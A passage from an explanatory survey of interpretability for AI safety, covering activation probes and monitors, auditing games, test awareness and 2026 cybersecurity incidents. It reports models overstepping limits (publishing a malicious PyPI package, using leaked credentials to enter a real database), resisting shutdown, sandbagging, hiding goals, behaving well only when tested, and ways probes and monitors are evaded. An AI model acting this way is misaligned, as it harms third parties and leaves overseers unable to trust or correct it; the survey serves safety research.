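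Earlier preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also favoured probes, which beat GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku on a public set of harmful prompts. Both models were small and cheap even then, so the result is only weak evidence of how probes compare with the best text monitors.

The most detailed comparison so far is Reflection AI's *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The company trained a probe on its model Beam, using about a million labelled passages from 52,387 conversations. The conversations came from real use, outside suppliers and software that attacked models automatically. The probe is nonlinear, with about 350,000 weights, and keeps a running summary of the conversation so that its score at each token can reflect earlier messages.

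The researchers compared it with three language models that read the text. They set each monitor's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate, deliberately difficult set. The results for the probe and for Kimi K3, one of the text monitors, were:

| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected in agents' conversations | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Single harmful requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
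| Single harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's advantage was clearest in long conversations with agents, which resemble its training data. On single requests, all three text monitors did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false alarms. The figures for coding sessions aren't fully comparable, because the text monitors judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token and so had many more chances to make a mistake.

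The probe's 20-point lead over Kimi K3 may also come partly from the labels. A language model produced them by answering a series of questions about each passage, and the probe learned from a million of them. Kimi K3 had the written policy and one attempt at each passage. The probe may therefore have learned how this particular labelling process classifies borderline passages, which would help it less if a different judge supplied the labels.

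Running the probe on an extra graphics processor cut Beam's output by 0.6% when 64 people used it at once. Running the probe on a shared processor cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated system from the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam. These attacks had got past Beam's existing safeguards in 8.27% of attempts. With the probe added, 0.56% of attempts would have succeeded and gone unflagged. The attacking system had no access to the probe's outputs, so it couldn't adapt to them. Even so, for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, at least one successful attack got past the probe.

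### Sparse autoencoders did not make better probes

An ordinary probe can use anything that separates its training examples, including accidental differences that disappear in new text. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a solution because, if their features match the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of those features should rely less on accidental differences and do better on unfamiliar prompts.

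In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained SAE-based probes and ordinary linear probes to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts. The SAE-based probes did not generalise better. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority as part of a shift towards practical safety problems, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The known faults of SAEs could explain why they failed to beat a much simpler method at detecting a known kind of harm. Their reconstructions leave out part of each activation, and that part may contain information a probe could have used. Absorption could also make a monitor miss cases, just as the entry for female names was not active for "Lily". SAEs may still help when researchers don't know what to look for, since an ordinary probe can find only what somebody has labelled.

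### Probes for deception and the problem of rare events

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception from the activations of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used answers to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in different situations, such as one where the model hid insider trading from its boss. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

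Even if these rates held up in real use, most alarms would be false, because deception is presumably rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of bad cases, raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, and checks a million responses, of which one in 10,000 is bad. There are then 100 bad responses, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

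95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

False alarms are a bigger problem in long tasks. If an agent takes 100 steps and each harmless step has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, 63% of harmless tasks will set off at least one. Stopping the agent at every alarm would make it almost useless.

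The alarms would still help direct attention. A flagged response in the example is about 94 times as likely to be bad as one chosen at random, and a slower monitor would need to check only about 10,000 responses instead of a million. If the second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, it would confirm 90 of the 95 real cases and about 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. If both monitors made the same mistakes, the second would remove none of the false alarms.

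Some developers already organise their monitoring this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring system. The layers above are, in order, a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and a human response.

### What counts as a deceptive example?

Measuring the 95% in this calculation requires researchers to know which test responses were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that they usually don't. Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Whether a response is strategically deceptive depends on what the model believes and wants, which a transcript may not show.

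Some apparently deceptive behaviour may be closer to a reflex than to deliberate deception. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes, but a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor or just picked up a habit of describing applicants of some nationalities harshly.

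Role-play causes a different problem, because a false statement may be fiction rather than a lie. In one test of honesty, the model's instructions say it is a secret service agent who has concealed a security breach, and the president then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if narrating a novel. This reply would count as dishonest under the test, though the model may have taken the question as a request to write fiction. The same doubt applies to the insider trading test, because the model plays a trading program in an invented company.

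Instructions can also seem to change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. By contrast, personas from the honesty test almost always disappeared after a single request to stop role-playing. If the instructions had changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie, and a perfect lie detector should not have flagged it.

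A probe trained to detect deception learns whatever separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones. Suppose all the deceptive examples come from fictional scenarios and all the honest ones from ordinary chat. A probe that detects fiction would score perfectly on these examples but miss a model that lied about its real work. Testing it on more fictional scenarios wouldn't expose the error.

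One possible solution is to label a response as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Those labels are fairly reliable, but every positive example then contains words about deception, and a probe may learn to detect the words. Such a probe would fail when the model deceived without writing down its intention, which is when people need it. In 2025, Smith and colleagues observed that the most sophisticated known cases of deception relied on written reasoning, but AISI's later results make this less reassuring.

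Researchers could instead try to detect any statement the model knows to be false. This category includes strategic lies, and examples of it are easier to produce. But researchers would still have to find out what the model believes and decide whether a line in a story counts as false. Training a model to deceive gives researchers more control over the examples, but the trained behavior may be another reflex rather than strategic deception.

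Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless. Researchers can change one detail of a situation, such as what the listener already knows, and see whether the model changes its story accordingly. Lying only when the lie could work is better evidence of strategy than lying regardless. But each example takes careful work, and a large test set would need many. Real incidents could supply more convincing cases. Lindsey mentions models that tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, but investigators still have to establish why the models did so.

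### Models that put activations into words

A probe answers one question that researchers chose in advance, while an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer many questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's input, where the embeddings of ordinary tokens would go, and add a question in plain language, such as "What is this model trying to hide?" They train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know.

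To check an oracle, researchers need facts that they know but that the oracle could not infer from the text. One way is to fine-tune a secret into a model, such as a word it must never output, and ask the oracle for it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found that their oracles could recover information that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that was not in the prompt. This is better evidence than a correct description of the prompt, which anyone who read the prompt could give.

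Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns an activation h into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

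h → description → ĥ

The researchers train both copies to make ĥ as close to h as possible. The second copy gets only the description, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, but they were readable. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions also became more informative as training went on. They could reveal facts about a user that the conversation only implied, such as an occupation.

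The method was more useful when Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model represented its situation as a test, although its output never mentioned this. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings by using other interpretability methods and changing the prompts. Anthropic's J-lens also detects concepts that do not appear in a model's output, but it produces a list of words rather than a description. Anthropic has since published a version of the J-lens that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

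A fluent description can contain invented details. Suppose the first copy writes "a nurse in Ohio asking about night shifts", and the activation contains nothing about Ohio. If that detail hardly affects how well the second copy rebuilds the activation, training does little to remove it. Researchers could test a single claim by deleting it from the description and measuring whether the reconstruction gets worse.

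Success on known facts doesn't guarantee success on unknown ones either. An oracle may be good at recovering secret words, since researchers can create thousands of models with secret words, but still be poor at recognising a plan to deceive. Researchers would need confirmed examples of such plans to measure its accuracy on them, and deception probes face the same difficulty.

### Is an unreliable layer worth having?

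Neel Nanda argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. The methods make errors, researchers have no good way to measure how much the methods miss, and failing to find deception in a model doesn't prove there is none. A more capable model might also learn to hide its intentions from these methods. Nanda thought black-box methods couldn't be highly reliable either, and recommended using interpretability as one layer of defence among several, where even an unreliable method is useful if it catches some of what the others miss.

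The arithmetic supports this as long as the layers fail in different cases. If a text monitor and a probe each miss 20% of deceptive acts, and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. But if both miss the same acts, 20% still get through, and the developer may wrongly believe that the second layer has made the system safer. A critic of Nanda's argument can point out that a scheming model would look for acts that both monitors miss. Developers might also create such acts by accident, since training a model against a probe can teach it to evade the probe. Nobody can measure how much the misses overlap without confirmed cases of deception.

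For misuse by people, researchers can measure the overlap, and the results support Nanda. The Beam probe flagged most of the attacks that had already got past the model's other safeguards. For deception by the model itself, researchers don't yet have similar results to answer the critic's objection, so developers shouldn't treat a probe that flags nothing as evidence that a model is honest. When a probe does flag something, the result is easier to use, because investigators can check it against the model's actions, its logs and how it behaves when they change the situation.

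## Can interpretability find and explain misaligned behaviour?

An alarm from a probe can show investigators where to look for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, such as misleading a user or failing a test on purpose. Investigators still have to work out what the model is doing and why. Ordinary models are a poor test of whether internal methods help with this, because nobody has a complete list of a model's flaws to compare with what investigators find.

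Researchers therefore use auditing games. The organisers train a flaw into a model, called a model organism, and ask people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. White-box methods succeed if investigators using them find flaws that investigators using black-box methods miss, or find the same flaws with less work. The game also needs some models without the flaw, because otherwise an investigator who reported a problem every time would get a perfect score.

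### A hidden goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who hadn't been told the goal tried to uncover it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says sparse autoencoders are good for uncovering hidden goals, even though they disappointed the team as probes. The team thinks investigators who already know what they are looking for are better off building a dataset to study it directly.

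When investigators succeed in a game using a tool, that doesn't show they needed it. Organisers can find out only by giving similar investigators the same model without the tool, which is expensive when the investigators are people. Anthropic has since turned the model from this game into a test for software agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents were better at finding the root cause of the model's misalignment when they could use natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words. Some of the agents using these autoencoders succeeded without access to the data that had made the model misaligned.

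This last result matters because an investigator who can search the training data might find the flaw without studying the model, and outside auditors often can't see that data. But the test covers only one misaligned model, so it can't show how often the agents would report a flaw in a sound model.

### Models that fail tests on purpose

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditing game harder by letting the organisers try to mislead the investigators. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which worries safety researchers because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

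A team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, that did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. To show that they still had the ability, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models had to score within five points of the models they were made from, but the team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. Marks and colleagues' game had no decoys of this kind.

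A second team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three sound models. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, and would get one or none right about 19% of the time. The score alone is therefore weak evidence about the methods.

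The first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, including the probabilities it gave to different answers, so their wrong answers looked like those of a model that couldn't do any better. Reading the answers therefore didn't expose them. The probes were much more useful, and correctly indicated deception by one sandbagger on many tests, but they also raised false alarms about models that weren't sandbagging but had odd habits such as double negatives. The investigators made mistakes partly because they found the probes' results hard to trust and relied too much on the answers and prompts.

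In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly.

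Developers who only want to know what a model can do don't need to tell these cases apart. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training before tests, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. The training has to use examples from the test in question, because training on other tests didn't work. For this purpose, training worked better than the probes, though it requires no understanding of the model's internals.

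After the game, the researchers also tried SAEs and probes designed to detect sandbagging. Both showed promise, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that these methods would have been enough to win the game. They also caution that models that sandbag in practice could be easier to catch if they reasoned about their strategy in writing, or harder if they resisted attempts to bring out their abilities.

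### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tests it recognised

Anthropic faced a related problem with a real model in 2025. Its alignment tests put a model in situations where it could misbehave and measure how often it does. When the company ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

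Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a steering vector for a model's awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. With this awareness partly suppressed, the model showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

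The 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. It could be too low, because the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, or too high, because steering has side effects. A confused or careless model might do something harmful for reasons unrelated to whether it thinks it is being tested. The DeepMind team considers ruling this out a core difficulty of the approach, and the rise from 0% to 8% isn't enough to rule it out.

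Researchers can narrow down the explanation by steering with random directions of the same length. If these directions raised the measured rate to 7%, most of the increase would be damage from steering in general. If they raised it only to 0.5%, the direction for test awareness would clearly matter more, though it could also affect something else, such as how cautious the model is. Researchers could check whether the steered model behaves worse in situations it had never suspected of being tests, where removing suspicion should change nothing.

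Researchers could also make the tests more realistic without changing the model's activations. If the same misbehaviour appeared, that would separately support the explanation. But realistic tests are hard to write and will probably get harder to write as models improve, which is the main reason for suppressing the model's awareness of being tested by changing its activations.

Even with these doubts, the case is good evidence that white-box methods can be useful. Developers were no longer learning much from the ordinary tests, and a simple change to the activations recovered some of the lost information. The case is much weaker evidence that anyone understands how the model recognises tests.

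The problem has continued in later models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview seemed even more aware of being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. In Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders had found signs of this awareness that the model didn't put into words. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether these signs varied as expected. The signs appeared more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. These checks are sensible, but an autoencoder that had only learned what test prompts look like might also pass them.

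### Tracing a fault to the training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and still did so when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the switch did not depend on that word. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, based on slight and misleading cues. The researchers examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and in all five the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model used it.

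This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. It is one of the clearest cases of a white-box method helping to find the cause of a fault in a commercial model. Someone could also have found the examples by searching the data for prompts whose answers were in a different language, but only if they had thought to look for that.

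The descriptions can contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for repeated themes. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises, and it later found a fourth. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

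The company was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model also took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs.

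In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as a sign that the model had made an honest mistake. It then investigated whether the model really believed what it wrote, and most of the evidence came from methods that don't look inside the model:

- **Evidence out of context:** The researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received from its tools, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the reasoning during the incident had clearly done so for only about 1%.
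- **Questions:** They paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, the rate was near zero. Over the whole transcript, it was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that its answer was private (27% against 13%).
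- **Edited transcripts:** They added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way.

These experiments suggest that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It could recognise a real system, but stronger hints changed only what it wrote, not what it did. Very clear evidence did affect its actions. When the researchers added a line stating that a server was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

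Anthropic then looked in the activations for signs that the model doubted its own claims. One tool, the T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of tokens in sentences where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text, gave a more direct result. In its reasoning, the model explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the descriptions indicated that something was real.

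But the model was using real websites, and its activations could carry information about this even if it had drawn no conclusion. An activation at a payment page might lead to a description of "a real checkout page" simply because the page looked like one. To interpret the 19%, researchers would need to know how often the autoencoder describes simulated things as real.

Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, and found consistent signs in 103 (about 4%). One description, for example, was of the model "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may only describe the text, in which the model was arguing that it could continue. It calls the white-box evidence inconclusive on its own and "weakly suggestive" of a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal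 state.

There were even fewer signals in an internal research model that had broken into outside systems after concluding that it was in a replica of the internet. When the researchers asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 answers, but continued with the task in 210 of those. The autoencoder showed consistent signs of rationalisation in only 10 of the 210. For comparison, the researchers checked answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found no such signs. If they checked only the other 15 answers, this result means little, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would contain no cases about half the time.

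The researchers explained a third incident by asking questions and editing transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that it had permission. In unedited reruns, it acted against the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was real barely changed that rate (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. An explicit instruction from the operator stopped the behaviour. The model's assumption about permission therefore explains its behaviour much better than confusion about whether the company was real.

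Internal methods played a supporting role in the investigation. Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Relying on that writing is a little uncomfortable, since the investigation was partly about whether it was honest. The tests with edited transcripts are therefore more convincing, because they measure what the model does and not just what it reports.

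White-box methods had given some warning before the incidents came to light. In its safety report on Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless actions, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model represented these actions as transgressive. But the company concedes that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. Its researchers also failed to find a single cause of the biased reasoning in the model's training.

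One result suggests a use for white-box methods. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Other safeguards, including classifiers that block cyberattacks, would have caught it. A monitor that used activations might be less likely to be misled by such claims, but nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise if it relied on signals as weak as these.

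### Finding features in long transcripts

The Mythos 5 transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions, so even deciding which activations to examine is difficult. An ordinary SAE describes each token separately. If a reply has 500 tokens and 50 features are active at each, the investigator has 25,000 feature activations to look through. Many of them concern grammar or particular words rather than safety.

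Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic trained an SAE to reconstruct the residual stream averaged over a whole turn (one message from the user or the model). With the same settings as an ordinary SAE, this turn-averaged SAE would give 50 active features for the whole reply. In one example, a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was for wrong answers to number puzzles.

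In 77% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the turn-averaged SAE features to the ordinary ones as a complete description of a turn. But the turn-averaged features were worse for identifying one turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features, which often identify specific phrases. Averaging could also hide a brief but important event, just as averaging a probe's scores can hide a short harmful passage. These results are preliminary and measure how well the features describe a conversation, not whether they help investigators find more flaws.

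### Problems solved without internal evidence

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied why a model resisted shutdown. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites this study as an example of testing an explanation by finding a very small change to the prompt that stops the behaviour.

Suppose a model is told to finish a list of tasks, and it disables a program that would shut it down halfway through. It might be trying to preserve itself, or it might just be giving the tasks priority. A researcher can test this without examining the model's activations by adding a sentence to the instructions saying that shutdown takes priority over the tasks. If the model stops resisting, the second explanation becomes more likely. The DeepMind team sees little difference between designing such an edit and designing a good activation patching experiment, because both change one thing at a time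 to rule out other explanations.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes a similar point about GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the instructions given to the model. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of circuits, weights or activations gave warning of the problem or helped to fix it. Potts is optimistic about interpretability in the long run and had hoped to cite it as a success for safety, but could not do so in this case.

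Potts wrote this in August 2025, before the Sonnet 4.5 case, which is a partial answer. Anyone who reads enough of a model's replies can see sycophancy, so there was little need to look inside the model. There is much more reason to use white-box methods on a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. For now, Potts would still judge risk mainly by having large teams of people and AIs try to make a model misbehave, while investing in interpretability for when such testing starts to fail.

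### What an outside reviewer relied on

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

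Interpretability therefore can't have been the main basis for their agreement. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), so any evidence from activations reached them through the company's own account. Anthropic gives four arguments there that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One relies on its alignment assessment, which includes interpretability. The others rely on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and the way it trained the current models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

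Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Under a separate agreement, METR is to investigate the cybersecurity incidents with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff, who may share confidential information.

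## Can interpretability improve training without spoiling its own tests?

An audit can find a fault only after training has produced it. If researchers can detect a bad trait in a model's activations, they might use that signal during training to stop the model from acquiring the trait. This would help most with faults that nobody can see in the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

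Training a model against a probe may change the probe's score without changing the behaviour it is meant to detect. Suppose a harmful answer gives the activation (3, 0) and a harmless one gives (0, 0), and a probe scores harmfulness by the first number. If training penalises a high score, the model could learn to stop giving harmful answers. It could also keep giving them but learn to represent them as (0, 3), with later layers using the second number to produce the same answers as before. The probe would then score every answer as harmless. The penalty drops by the same amount in both cases, so researchers can't use it to tell which one has happened.

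### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. To compute one for "evil", researchers have a model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, then take the difference between the average activations under each prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

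To keep a model from becoming more evil during fine-tuning, researchers use this vector to steer it towards evil while it trains. The vector supplies the trait that the training data would otherwise have pushed into the weights, so much less of the trait should remain once training ends and the steering stops.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using four sets of about 5,400 examples of insecure code or bad legal, medical or security advice. They compared it with a penalty for drifting from the original model's output probabilities, and with *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which tells the model to be malicious during training and drops the instruction afterwards. They also tried better data, adding 5% of ordinary helpful conversations. They chose conversations that deliberately misaligned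 models found much harder to predict than the aligned model did. Averaged over the four subjects, the results were:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Selected data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
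| Drift penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |

The last column shows how much the model learned of what the data taught. A method that stops a model from learning to give bad legal advice might also stop it from learning harmless things. The persona vector had mixed results on ordinary tasks. It raised scores on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%. But in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, the vector prevented a smaller Qwen model from learning school maths. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the vector, stayed at 66% with a weak one and fell to 38% with a strong one. Mixing in ordinary conversations did no harm. Kaczér and colleagues therefore recommend selected data, which requires no access to activations.

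However, mixing other data into the training set can hide a trait from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, 25% were misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues used eight general questions in three formats, so their tests are only a limited check for hidden misalignment, whether the defence is selected data or a persona vector.

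Persona vectors can also screen data before training. Researchers run the original model on the data and measure how far its activations point along each vector. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested the method on false data with no harmful content. They found that training Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to maths problems could make over 60% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned.

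They then taught the model false versions of 12 facts in two ways. One dataset came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The dataset of instructed lies caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Both datasets scored higher for dishonesty on the persona vectors than matching true data did, but the scores didn't predict which dataset would cause more misalignment. Still, the vectors detected something that text filters missed, since a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets.

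A truthfulness probe was more informative after training. The more strongly the model still represented the true fact while asserting the false one, the more misaligned it was. The correlation was 0.96 for the instructed lies. A developer could use the probe to check an update, but by then the model has already learned from the data. Screening with persona vectors also covers only the traits somebody thought to include.

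### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It removes the directions for an unwanted concept from a model's activations throughout training, so that the model can't use the concept to fit the data. Someone first has to identify these directions, for example among principal components or sparse autoencoder features.

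Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that removing a concept is too drastic, because the model may need it for legitimate work. Their method, GRASP, only prevents training from making the model rely on it more. They fine-tune once in the ordinary way and find the single pattern uvᵀ that accounts for most of the change in each weight matrix, on the theory that a persona shared by every example will dominate. They discard that model and train again, removing the pattern from every update g:

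g′ = g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

They compared GRASP with published results for CAFT on a coding model with 32 billion weights, trained to write insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, and it wrote vulnerable code on 94% of test tasks. CAFT with principal components reduced these figures to 0.5% and 85%, and CAFT with SAE features reduced them to 2.4% and 87%. With GRASP, they were 0.0% and 92%. The gap between 0.5% and zero is only about four answers in 800, so the better evidence for GRASP is that the model learned more of its task than it did with CAFT.

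Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also trained a small model on financial advice from Reddit, choosing posts that leaned to the political right. GRASP more than halved the resulting political drift. The model's advice scored 0.99 out of 5 for content with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, but the original model had scored 1.69. A developer who wanted good financial advice would have done better to keep the original model or find other data.

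Instead of removing directions, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised SAE features. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a misaligned copy and looked for features that could both cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the copy. They selected 20, and for each feature that was stronger in the misaligned copy they added this penalty to the training loss:

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

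Here z is the feature's activation in the model during training, and z₀ is its activation in the original model. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature above its original level. For features that had become weaker, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised decreases instead. Across six subjects, this cut emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4%. The method worked better than persona vectors, inoculation prompts and a drift penalty, but they did not compare it with selected data.

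When they trained for longer, the misalignment came back, even with a strong penalty. It disappeared again when they patched in the original model's activations at the layer where they had applied the penalty. They also found new features at that layer that could produce the misalignment. Training had evidently bypassed the original 20 features, so someone who watched only those could have missed the misalignment's return.

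The ranking of these methods is still uncertain. Riché, Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) covers nine combinations of wanted and unwanted traits. On average, CAFT did worse than persona vectors or inoculation prompts. Persona vectors were more useful when no prompt could bring out the unwanted trait, and worked in two of three such cases. A method that trains temporary extra weights to show the trait, then discards them, worked in all three without requiring anyone to find a direction for the trait. All these results had wide margins of error.

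### Rewards from internal features

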